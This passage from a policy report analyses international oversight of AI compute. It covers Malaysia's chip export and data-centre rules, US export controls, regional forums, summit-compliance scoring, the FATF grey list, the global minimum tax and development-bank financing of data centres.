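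The rule relies on a "catch-all" clause in that law. Export control laws normally apply to a published list of goods, and a catch-all clause extends them to unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has good reason to suspect that someone will misuse them. In Malaysia, the exporter must then notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the clause covers goods that might help someone make or spread weapons of mass destruction. Most buyers of AI chips want them for other purposes, so an exporter might be able to challenge the refusal of a permit in court. MITI presented the rule as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list, which would give the permits a firmer legal basis.

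Malaysia could introduce the rule quickly because it already had an export control law, and other countries with such laws could copy it just as quickly. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines have laws for this purpose, and their governments could probably use them for chips. Countries that have not fully implemented the resolution would need to legislate first.

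But a copy would have the same weakness as the original, which covers chips leaving the country but not those imported to stay. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, nor does it require data centres to disclose their users. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Johor without any chips crossing the border. This problem arose in November 2026, when the government faced questions about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which allegedly channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. Megaspeed said that it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously.

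Two weeks later the US put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. MITI had Malaysia's investment agency tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. So Malaysia applied an American decision to its own data centres, although its minister had recently doubted that any Malaysian law covered the conduct.

Malaysia also cannot easily tell whether chips have left without a permit, because it does not know how many arrived. Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the US for a list of the importers.

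The US government will soon know much more than Malaysia's about new chip shipments to Malaysia. Under the November rule, suppliers to Malaysia and the four other newly listed countries must either apply for a licence or, if the buyer is headquartered in the US, send BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report must include the product, the quantity, the processing performance and the ultimate parent of each company involved. Together, the licence applications and reports would give BIS, but not Malaysia, most of the information needed for a chip register.

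The planned Malaysian disclosure law would give the government some information of its own. The three measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Who reports | What they report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's permit rule, July 2025 | Anyone sending American AI chips out of or through Malaysia | The shipment, before it leaves | Chips that stay in the country |
| Malaysia's planned disclosure law | Data-centre companies | Operators, locations, electricity use and numbers of imported chips | Chips outside US export controls |
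| US monthly reports, November 2026 | Suppliers of buyers with US headquarters in the five countries | Product, quantity, performance, destination and companies involved | What the buyer uses the chips for |

Johari has limited the disclosure law to graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) that are subject to US export controls. Operators would not have to declare any others, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This limit makes sense if the aim is to satisfy Washington, but it leaves a gap in compute oversight that will widen as other countries make better chips, because a training run is just as large on Chinese chips as on American ones.

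Malaysia will also have trouble collecting the information. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Jakarta Post that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Many are colocation companies, which rent space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own chips, and which may not know who ultimately uses those chips. Tan recommends that operators report through a secure and confidential channel. A colocation company can at least measure each tenant's electricity use, and the planned law covers electricity. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027.

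Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their sales. A government could build on those contracts, since the partners must already collect some of the information it needs. But Nvidia chose the limit and can change it, and it earns more when its partners sell more.

### What the permit rule earned Malaysia

Sixteen months after Malaysia introduced its permit rule, the US added it to the countries that need licences for advanced chips. The Philippines, which had no comparable rule for AI chips, was not added. Malaysia's experience therefore gives other governments little reason to act early. However, the US was responding to the number of chips in Malaysia and the suspicion that some had gone to China, so a weaker rule might have led to harsher treatment.

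The new American rule offers a small reward for good export controls. When BIS decides on a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's controls are and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. This is the closest current US policy comes to the club approach. However, governments cannot plan on getting a licence, because BIS has not set a standard that guarantees one to countries that meet it. The rule also does not reward countries for overseeing training runs, because its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

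Under the rule, BIS adds up the computing power that a restricted customer uses across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. A company with linked buildings in Johor and Singapore therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing between them. ASEAN could use the same definition for training runs, but it would not cover a customer who divided the work among unconnected providers.

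ASEAN could also bargain for information. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told The Straits Times that the group should engage seriously with the US on the chip controls. Singapore's authorities say that they received limited information or help from their American counterparts when they investigated several companies, including Megaspeed, in 2025. Four ASEAN members that face the same licences could jointly ask BIS to share the monthly reports that cover their territory, in return for the better enforcement that the US wants. The reports would give the four governments the beginnings of a chip register.

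### IPEF, APEC and Pax Silica

The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), probably the body Heim and colleagues meant, has a binding agreement on supply chains. IPEF's 14 partners signed the agreement in November 2023, and it entered into force in February 2024. It created a council that prepares plans for important goods and a network that governments can use to contact each other during a shortage. Semiconductors were among the first subjects the council took up.

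The council could in principle ask members how many AI chips they import and from whom. But governments built it to keep goods moving, and members that report a shortage expect help, whereas disclosing a large stock of AI chips might attract new controls. The partners also failed to agree on IPEF's trade chapter, which would have contained any rules on data, after the US withdrew support for some of its own digital proposals in 2023.

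The greater difficulty is weak American interest. Donald Trump promised as a candidate in 2023 to scrap IPEF, and his administration has preferred to deal with countries one at a time. IPEF can stay in force while its members pay it little attention, but in that state it is of little use for compute oversight, which would need the US to supply most of the information.

APEC cannot bind its members, but together they have more of the world's compute than the members of any other body covered here. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that two members, the US and China, had about 90% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Taiwan is also a member. An accurate APEC compute register would therefore cover nearly all of the world's compute.

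APEC leaders meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025 adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. It covers economic growth, skills and investment in infrastructure. Both the US and China accepted it, which shows they can still agree on a text about AI when it requires nothing that either objects to. China took the chair for 2026, with the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November. The chair has considerable influence over what ministers discuss, but China had little reason to propose a register, which would have shown the US where the largest Chinese clusters are.

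A more practical model is APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which date from 2011. Each economy decides whether to take part. A company in a participating economy can ask an approved outside organisation to certify that it protects customers' data, and a regulator in its home economy can act against it if it breaks the rules after being certified. Compute providers could earn a similar certificate for checking their customers. Outside organisations would do the inspections, so APEC would not need its own inspectors.

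China never took part in those privacy rules, however, and in 2022 the US and six partners set up a separate forum to develop the system and admit countries from outside APEC. A compute certificate would probably follow the same course. Once it imposed substantive requirements, the willing members would be better off running it outside APEC, but that would give up APEC's one advantage, which is that China is a member.

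The US has meanwhile started its own group, Pax Silica, based on a non-binding declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first signatories, in December 2025, included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Several members are home to companies that make the equipment and materials for advanced chips, so the group could in theory grow into the kind of club that Heim and colleagues describe.

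Membership of Pax Silica has not so far brought secure access to chips. The November rule introduced new licence requirements for both Singapore and the Emirates, and other governments can see that both signed and still have to apply. Pax Silica also does not cover what developers train. It could plausibly replace IPEF on supply chains, but it would serve for compute oversight only if the US wanted to use it that way.

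### The African Union

Africa has little of the world's AI compute. The Oxford team's 2025 census found AI chips there only in South Africa. If the African Union agreed to oversee training runs, nearly all of them would for now take place on other continents.

The African Union's member states endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The strategy treats compute as something Africa needs to build or gain access to, along with reliable electricity, data and skilled people. It also calls for governments to manage AI's risks, but it focuses more on bias, jobs and dependence on foreign companies than on very large training runs. Turobov and colleagues find that the African Union stresses data sovereignty, meaning African control over African data, as a defence against "digital colonialism". The African Union also builds its own institutions because it wants to help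 write global rules.

A customer check that sent African companies' records to the US government would fit badly with that policy. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for American allies, reports should go to the customer's own government. This arrangement would suit the African Union much better, if the US government trusted the governments concerned and they had regulators able to use the reports.

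The African Union can make treaties, but the process can be slow. African leaders adopted the Malabo Convention, which covers cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data protection, in June 2014. It needed 15 ratifications to enter into force and didn't take effect until June 2023. By then, just over a quarter of the 55 members had ratified it. Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, which are among the members most likely to host large data centres, had not.

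At that pace, a compute treaty adopted in 2027 would enter into force in 2036. Training compute grows so fast that any compute figure in it would be badly outdated by then.

The Malabo Convention may have been unusually slow to take effect. The African Continental Free Trade Area agreement needed 22 ratifications and entered into force in May 2019, only 14 months after leaders signed it. Governments expected to gain from trade, while the benefits of a cybersecurity treaty were harder to see. A compute treaty that brought members chips or money might therefore enter into force faster than the Malabo Convention did, but one that only required reporting probably would not.

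National governments also passed laws before the Malabo Convention took effect. Kenya adopted a data protection law in 2019 and Egypt in 2020. Compute governance could develop the same way. One or two countries might adopt a register when they get their first large data centres, and the African Union could offer the rest a model text. Members of the free trade area could later add common rules for compute providers to its 2024 protocol on digital trade. Until there are more providers to regulate, though, a model law would take less effort than a treaty and achieve nearly as much.

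### Hosts, rule-takers or voting blocs

The African Union's influence comes mainly from votes. It gained a permanent seat in the G20 in September 2023, so it can object to a text there like any other member. At the UN, 54 of the 193 member states are African. Together with ASEAN's members they number 65, which gives them about a third of the votes in any General Assembly decision on the future of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

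Given what both bodies have written about AI so far, these votes would more readily support a text on access to compute than one on oversight. Supporters of oversight would have to offer something in return for them. They would also have to deal with governments that do not always act together. Indonesia and Ethiopia helped found China's WAICO, while Singapore signed Pax Silica.

Southeast Asia matters more as a host of compute than as a rule-maker, and for now its governments mostly follow US rules. The Straits Times reports that Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in November that Malaysia would comply with whatever rules the relevant country sets. A regional body adds little when its members are each adjusting to US rules separately.

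Host countries have some bargaining power, however. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank told The Business Times that large American cloud companies face limits on building at home and may expand abroad, and Malaysia has electricity ready for them. A Malaysian law would also cover companies headquartered in the US, which the American rule largely exempts. The US government does not require these companies to report what they train in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government could, as a condition of operating there.

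The reporting duty would risk annoying the US, and a developer that disliked it could train its models in Texas and use Johor only to serve customers. The duty could be light enough that few developers would move their training to avoid it. Malaysia could ask data centres to report any customer that uses 10,000 advanced chips for a month, which on the earlier assumptions comes to about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. A colocation company that cannot see its tenants' chips could report any tenant that draws 14 megawatts of power for AI for a month. Malaysia could put both thresholds in the data-centre bill it expects to debate in 2027, and Singapore, as ASEAN's chair that year, could invite other members to adopt them.

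## Whether governments carry out what such forums agree

If ASEAN, the G7 or the G20 agreed on a threshold for reporting training runs, each member would still have to write it into national law. Researchers at the University of Toronto check every year whether governments keep their summit promises, and find that G7 and G20 members mostly do, but their method does not show whether governments acted because of the promises. Two other cases give better evidence of whether international agreements change what governments do. The FATF publicly lists countries with weak rules against money laundering, and those countries tend to lose foreign capital. A global minimum tax on large companies became law in dozens of countries, but the US then obtained an exemption from parts of it for its own companies.

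### How the Toronto groups score promises

The G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars and students, has published compliance reports since 1996. After each summit, it chooses a small number of promises and searches public sources for what each member did about them before the next summit. Its sister organisation, the G20 Research Group, applies the same method to the G20.

A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the formula that turns an average score S into a percentage P:

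P = 50 × (S + 1)

The percentages are easy to misread. If every member kept only part of a promise, the average score would be 0, which converts to 50%. A G7 score of 88% can mean that six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) complied fully and two complied partly.

The groups have scored these four AI promises, among others:

| Summit | Promise | Score | Average for all promises scored from that summit |
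|---|---|---|---|
| G20, Rome 2021 | Advance the G20 AI Principles, with small firms' needs in mind | +0.45 (73%) | 71% |
| G20, New Delhi 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | +1.00 (100%) | 85% |
| G7, Apulia 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | +0.88 (94%) | 92% |
| G7, Kananaskis 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms, including access to compute | +0.75 (88%) | 80% |

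The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) applied a fairly strict standard to the Rome promise. For full marks, a member needed strong action, such as new money or laws, in all five areas that the AI Principles recommend to governments, and some of that action had to help small firms in particular. Ten members met the standard, nine met part of it, and South Africa failed.

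The New Delhi commitment was much easier to meet, because leaders had promised little more than to cooperate and keep talking. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) accepted verbal affirmations as one kind of evidence and gave all 20 members the top score. Argentina's evidence included a conference it had hosted and a UN resolution that the General Assembly had adopted by consensus.

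In *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) required at least four strong actions for full marks on the Apulia promise, and counted attending a meeting as a weak action. The Kananaskis promise is the only one of the four that mentions compute, which it treats as something small firms need. In *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) judged that Japan and the US had kept that promise only in part.

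Wu and Kaur scored compliance with 13 promises from the G20's 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro, none of which concerned AI. Compliance averaged 70%, close to the long-run G20 average of 71% given in Kirton (2025), *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit*.

John Kirton, who directs the G20 group, concludes in *G7 AI Governance* (2025) that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. He puts average compliance with the G7's AI promises at 92%, against 78% for all subjects. But the 92% covers only four of the 57 promises that G7 leaders made on AI between 2018 and 2024, including one to retrain workers and one to share research results. *G7 France* gives an average of 74% for a broader set of 22 digital and AI promises, slightly below the average for all subjects.

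### Action that matches a promise

The G7 Research Group's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) asks analysts to look for deliberate effort by governments, but says a government that fulfils a promise by chance can also count as compliant, because "strict causality between the summit commitment and compliant action is not required". This is practical, since volunteers with newspapers and government websites can rarely establish why a minister acted. But it means that a score records action consistent with a promise, whatever the cause.

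Argentina received full marks for the Rome promise partly because of two grant programmes dated 1 November 2021, the day after G20 leaders adopted their declaration. Officials must have designed the programmes before then. Similarly, the EU had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, six months before the Rome summit. Later work on the act fits the promise very well, but the promise cannot explain why the EU began that work.

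The method can also be too harsh on governments that act without publicity, because a member gets −1 when analysts find no evidence either way.

Action by states and provinces can also count towards a country's compliance. If G7 members promised to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, the laws in California, New York and Illinois could earn the US some credit, even though the federal government is trying to remove such laws. An analyst might instead treat the federal campaign as action against the promise and score the US −1. Both scores would be defensible, but neither would help an overseer much.

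Compliance scores also depend on which promises analysts choose to assess. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored 20 of the 148 made at Kananaskis. Under the manual, analysts should look first for important and representative promises, but they may also favour those that a government can carry out within a year and on which information is available. This method is poorly suited to a duty that takes three years to legislate.

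The G7 Research Group has tried to account for how ambitious promises are, mainly by looking at their verbs. It counts "build" and "promote" as ambitious, but not "continue" or "support". According to the group's manual, members' interim compliance with ambitious promises from 2025 averaged 78%, against 35% for unambitious ones. Most of that gap arises because the group halves the scores of unambitious promises before averaging them. Without the halving, their average was about 70%. A promise to "promote" talks on compute would count as ambitious even though it would be very easy to keep.

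The lowest score from Kananaskis is more informative for compute oversight than any of the AI scores. Leaders promised a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum criteria for the market and better ways to trace where minerals come from. That promise resembles a harmonised compute scheme with a chip register. Compliance with it scored −0.38 (31%). No member complied fully, and France, Germany and Japan got −1. Members had barely begun to write the common standard that this promise required more clearly than any other, though this is only one promise over one year.

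The US may also be less likely to keep a promise once the president who accepted it has left office. It scored 73% on the Kananaskis promises, which President Trump had accepted, and 27% on those from Rio, which President Biden had accepted two months before leaving office. Any compute promise in Britain's Manchester Compact would come a year before the next American presidential election.

To find out whether a forum changes what governments do, researchers would have to compare its members with similar countries outside it, or study what happens when it imposes a penalty. The second approach has been possible with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

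### How the FATF works

G7 leaders founded the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, when they were worried mainly about drug money. Its first 16 members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states. Within a year it had written 40 recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and that banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The FATF added rules on terrorist financing within about seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001.

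The FATF's recommendations are soft law. The FATF was not created by a treaty, and it has a small secretariat at the OECD's headquarters in Paris and about 40 members, including China, which joined in 2007. Nine regional bodies, including ones in the Caribbean and in eastern and southern Africa, apply the same standards to their own members. Together the network covers more than 200 countries and territories. Heim and colleagues propose it as the model for compute.

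Peer evaluation holds the system together:

1. Experts from other countries study a country's laws and then visit it to interview officials, banks and police.
2. They rate its laws against each of the 40 recommendations, and separately rate how well the system works in practice against 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminal money.
3. The other members debate the ratings and publish the report.
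4. A country with poor ratings usually gets a year to improve.
5. If problems remain, the government agrees to an action plan and the FATF puts the country on its public "grey list", which it updates three times a year.
6. Once the country has carried out the plan, assessors visit again, and the FATF removes it from the list.

The FATF keeps a separate blacklist of countries that do not cooperate or that leave very serious gaps. It asks its members to take extra precautions with these countries, up to cutting off some business altogether. In February 2021 the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, while 19 countries were on the grey list (Kida and Paetzold, 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*).

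Before it adopted this system, the FATF, which the G7 had created, named 23 countries and territories as "non-cooperative" in 2000 and 2001. Many were offshore financial centres, and governments objected that the FATF was judging states that had never joined. It stopped adding names and had emptied the list by 2006. In 2009, after the financial crisis, G20 leaders revived public listing, the FATF's main means of pressure, by asking it for a new list by February 2010.

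### What the grey list costs a country

The grey list puts pressure on governments through banks and investors, though it does not oblige anyone to stop doing business with a listed country. Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls this market enforcement. Banks and investors use the list as an easy way to judge risk. A bank that handles money from a listed country has to make more checks and may face questions from its own regulator, so it charges more or takes its business elsewhere. The listed government then hears complaints from its own banks and exporters, which gives it a reason to pass the laws.

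In a paper the IMF published, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF listed a country. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 3.6% of GDP, but these are separate estimates and need not add up to the total. They used quarterly data for 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Because a global crisis, a falling credit rating and many other things can also drive away capital, they selected control variables with a machine-learning method called lasso.

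The GDP in question is quarterly. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, 7.6% of one quarter's output is $1.9 billion.

Their paper also summarises earlier work by Kudrle, by Farias and de Almeida, by Balakina and colleagues, by Collin and colleagues, and by Morse, most of which found less:

| Study | Sample | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
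| Farias and de Almeida (2014) | 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 2000–2006 | Direct investment down 0.3–0.4 percentage points of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on bank inflows; some rise in outflows |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Payments over the SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments sent to the country |
| Morse (2019) | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down about 15–16% |

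A newer study from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the IMF paper's figure. It combines a machine-learning estimate with a comparison of flows just before and after the FATF publishes its decision. The comparison shows a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. This method is less likely to include the effects of a country's older problems, because those do not suddenly worsen on publication day.

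That is a serious concern with the larger estimate. Kida and Paetzold found that money was already leaving countries a few quarters before the announcement. They suggest that local investors knew more than foreign ones, but some of those countries may simply have been in trouble. They also found that inflows later recovered, possibly because investors had overreacted. For the $100 billion economy, the newer estimates imply a loss of roughly $300 million to $650 million in a quarter, which is enough for a finance minister to notice but far less than an embargo would cause.

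Lost capital matters here only if it leads governments to act. Morse found that countries on the FATF's list made terrorist financing a crime faster than similar countries that were not listed. In one of her cases, the FATF listed Thailand in 2010, Thai banks began to worry about their foreign business, and the government passed a law on terrorist financing in early 2013. The FATF removed Thailand from the list that June. This is much stronger evidence than a Toronto score because it connects a cost to a change in the law.

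### Laws on paper and banks that leave

Passing a law against money laundering does not necessarily reduce it. The FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. Results in practice were much worse, and only 9% of the countries assessed were effective at finding out who really owns companies. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized perhaps 0.2% of the money that criminals laundered through the financial system, though nobody knows the true total.

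Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the customer checks for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted an anonymous company, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the US. The havens, unlike the rich countries, had been under pressure from lists for years.

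The FATF has also been much gentler with the US, its most powerful member. Its evaluators gave the US the lowest possible rating on company ownership in 2016, but the FATF did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in January 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law. Turkey and South Africa, by contrast, both spent more than two years on the list despite being G20 members.

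The other main criticism is that banks abandon poor countries because checking customers there costs more than the business earns, a practice known as de-risking. It does the most damage when large banks close the accounts through which smaller foreign banks make international payments. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of these correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although payments grew. Low profits caused part of the decline, so the FATF is not responsible for all of it. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families.

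The FATF says that banks should judge customers one by one rather than drop whole countries. In 2024, 14 years after it revived the list, it changed its criteria so that the poorest countries would face listing less often and get more time to improve.

### Would the same method work for compute?

Many offshore centres profited from secrecy and changed their laws only under pressure, so governments did not fully share the interest in fighting crime that Heim and colleagues see as an advantage for the FATF. But all the G7 governments wanted the FATF in 1989, and the US pushed hardest for it after 2001. Compute oversight now lacks such a core of agreement, since the US government rejects global governance of AI. US reluctance could stop a compute version of the FATF, even though the reluctance of a smaller country like Panama could not stop the original.

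China is less of an obstacle to outside evaluation than one might expect, because it has already let foreign experts judge its regulators, at least on banking. An IMF-led team evaluated China for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which published the results in 2019. It would be harder to get China to accept similar evaluations of data centres with military uses.

Compliance with compute rules would be easier to check because fewer firms are involved. The FATF's rules cover many thousands of banks, as well as casinos, lawyers and estate agents, while a compute version would mainly cover a handful of large providers. The FATF and its regional bodies took about ten years to evaluate some 200 countries, and at that rate they could review the 33 in the Oxford team's latest census in less than two years. Reviewers could also repeat the shell-company experiment with every large provider by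 applying for 10,000 chips under a false name and seeing which providers ask questions, without actually renting any.

But having few firms also weakens the market pressure that makes the grey list work. That pressure depends on many banks and investors, each of which can stop doing business with a country and lose little. A compute provider that has spent billions of dollars on data centres in Malaysia cannot leave just because the country is listed. Its customers would also have little reason to leave. A bank risks fines if it handles dirty money from a listed country, whereas a developer that rents chips in a country with no reporting duty avoids some paperwork.

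Similar pressure would most likely come from lenders, but those who paused Malaysian data-centre deals were reacting to American export rules. A compute grey list would probably need a similar threat to work. Governments would have to impose the penalties themselves, for instance through the club approach, and each would be tempted to exempt friendly countries. A country without AI data centres would lose nothing under either kind of pressure.

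Nobody knows how much money criminals launder in a country, so FATF evaluators rely on laws, interviews and counts of prosecutions. Compute is easier to measure. A reviewer can compare a country's register with chip exports and electricity use, so purely formal compliance would be easier to expose than it is in banking. But a country with an excellent register could still learn of a dangerous model too late.

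De-risking could happen with compute too, and it would hurt the countries that already have the least. If serving a small market meant extra audits, a provider might serve it from Europe instead. The FATF's late correction suggests exempting countries without large clusters from the start. This would barely weaken the rules, because those countries cannot host the training runs the rules are meant to catch.

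### The minimum tax and the American exemption

The global minimum tax relies on a different kind of pressure. Countries had competed for decades to attract large companies with low taxes, and the OECD and the G20 spent years on the problem. G7 finance ministers agreed on a minimum rate of at least 15% in June 2021, and 136 countries and territories accepted a plan that October. G20 leaders endorsed it at the end of the month in Rome, at the same summit where they promised to advance the AI Principles.

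The tax applies to corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose such a group makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings, the group owes another €10 million to reach 15%. Three rules decide who collects it:

1. The country where the group made the profit may take the €10 million through a domestic top-up tax.
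2. If it does not, the country where the parent company is based can collect the money.
3. If that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can share it.

A government that keeps its low rate therefore gives money away to other treasuries, and the rate no longer attracts the company. Nobody has to inspect the government, put it on a list or persuade investors to leave. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others turned the plan into law, and even Ireland, which had built much of its economy on a 12.5% rate, introduced a top-up tax from 2024.

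The US helped to design the deal under President Biden, but Congress never passed the laws to carry it out. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the US. Under the deal's second and third rules, foreign governments could still tax American companies' profits that they thought the US had taxed too lightly. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill with a clause, section 899, that would have raised taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the US government considered unfair.

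The other G7 members gave way within weeks. On 28 June 2025 the G7 announced an understanding that groups with a US parent company would be exempt from the second and third rules, on the grounds that the US has its own minimum tax. Congress dropped section 899. The OECD's Secretary-General still gave G20 leaders a progress report on the minimum tax that November, according to RegFollower. In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories negotiating the tax accepted the exemption, effective from the start of that year.

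The exemption is partial. Ireland can still collect its domestic top-up tax from an American company's Irish profits. Other governments gave up the power to collect a top-up tax when the country where the profit arose, or the US itself, taxes too little.

A compute scheme could copy the order of the three rules. The country that hosts a data centre would have the first right to a report on any large training run there. If that country did not require a report, the developer's home country would. If neither did, any country where the developer sells the model could require one, much as the EU does now. A state with lax rules would then have little to offer a developer that wanted to avoid reporting. Governments would be slower to use this right than to collect tax in another country's place, because it would bring them information and work but no revenue.

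An exemption for American companies would also weaken a compute scheme more than it weakens the minimum tax. The minimum tax still covers large European and Asian companies, and host countries can still tax American companies on the profits they make there. But most of the world's AI compute is in the US and belongs to American companies. If the US government obtained the same terms for its developers, Malaysia could require them to report what they train in Johor, but no foreign government could require them to report a training run in Texas.

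## Tying development finance to participation

A government that would lose nothing by staying out of a compute scheme might still join for money. Heim and colleagues hoped that development banks could link participation to funding, but did not say how. The banks already help to pay for data centres large enough to train advanced models, mostly in Asia, and could attach conditions to such deals. None of the conditions they have described publicly concerns compute oversight. Their funding is also small compared with what the industry can raise elsewhere, which limits what they could ask for.

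### Four ways to attach a condition

Conditionality means making a loan, grant or investment depend on the recipient adopting a policy or meeting a standard. A bank could apply conditionality to compute oversight in four main ways. The checks and penalties below are inferences from how banks handle other conditions.

| Route | Who must act | Who would check | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
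| A clause in a data-centre loan | The company that owns the site | The lender's staff, or an engineer they hire | A higher interest rate, no further payments or early repayment |
| A bank-wide safeguard policy | Everyone who borrows for a large data centre | Bank staff before approval and during the loan; a complaints office | A plan to fix the problem, then a halt to payments |
| Reforms before budget lending | The government | Bank staff, who read the new law before the board votes | No loan; if the government repeals the law later, perhaps no next loan |
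| Eligibility rules for a regional fund | Member governments and users | The fund's secretariat | Loss of the fund's money or computing time |

A loan clause is the most direct route. Loan contracts already contain promises, called covenants, about matters such as insurance, debt and pollution. A bank could add a promise that the data centre's owner will report any customer that uses 10,000 advanced chips for a month, the same duty that Malaysia could put into its data-centre bill. If the owner broke the promise, the bank could demand its money back. But the bank would rarely want to lose a borrower that pays on time, and the owner of a profitable site could borrow elsewhere. Raising the interest rate until the owner complied would be a more believable threat.

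A safeguard policy would put the same duty into every data-centre loan a bank makes, so no borrower could negotiate it away. The model is the environmental and social standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies. People harmed by an IFC project can complain to its ombudsman. A complaints process would work less well for compute, because a data centre's neighbours would not notice an unreported training run, so complaints would have to come from employees or competitors.

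In budget lending, a government carries out agreed reforms, which the World Bank calls prior actions, and the bank then pays money into the government's general budget. This is the only one of the four routes that directly produces a national law, which could cover data centres the bank did not finance. But bank staff can confirm that a law exists much more easily than they can tell whether anyone enforces it.

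A regional fund keeps its leverage over members longest if it supplies computing time instead of cash. It could cut off a member that stopped applying the rules, whereas a bank loses most of its leverage once it has paid out a loan.

### What the banks finance

The World Bank (2026) describes a division of labour within its group. One arm lends to governments and supports their reforms, IFC lends to and invests in data-centre companies, and a third arm insures investors against political risk. IFC's recent deals include these:

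| Project | IFC's money | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yondr, Johor, Malaysia | Up to $150 million | 98 megawatts in the first phase, 300 planned |
| AirTrunk, Johor, Malaysia | Up to $175 million | More than 50 megawatts now, over 420 planned |
| YCO Cloud, the Philippines | Up to $170 million | 50 megawatts at two sites, plus a third site |
| Evolution, Bangkok, Thailand | About $150 million | 52 megawatts |
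| Sify, Mumbai area and Chennai, India | $71 million of a planned $371 million | 103 megawatts |
| Raxio, ten sites in Africa | Up to $100 million | 13.5 megawatts in total |

The figures for Yondr, Evolution and Raxio come from IFC (2024), IFC (2025) and an IFC project disclosure. The others are from Baxtel's *IFC to Invest Up to $175m in AirTrunk Data Centers in Johor*, w.media's *IFC approves US$ 170 million financing to Philippines data center firm* (2026) and Mint's *IFC plans $371 million investment in data centre operator Sify Infinit Spaces*. Together the commitments and plans total at most $1.1 billion.

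Some of these sites matter far more to an overseer than others. On the assumptions used earlier for the 20-megawatt data centre, Yondr's first phase could hold 70,000 AI chips and complete a run of 10^26 operations in 41 days. An average Raxio site, at 1.35 megawatts, would need about 300 days to reach even the EU's threshold if it held only AI chips.

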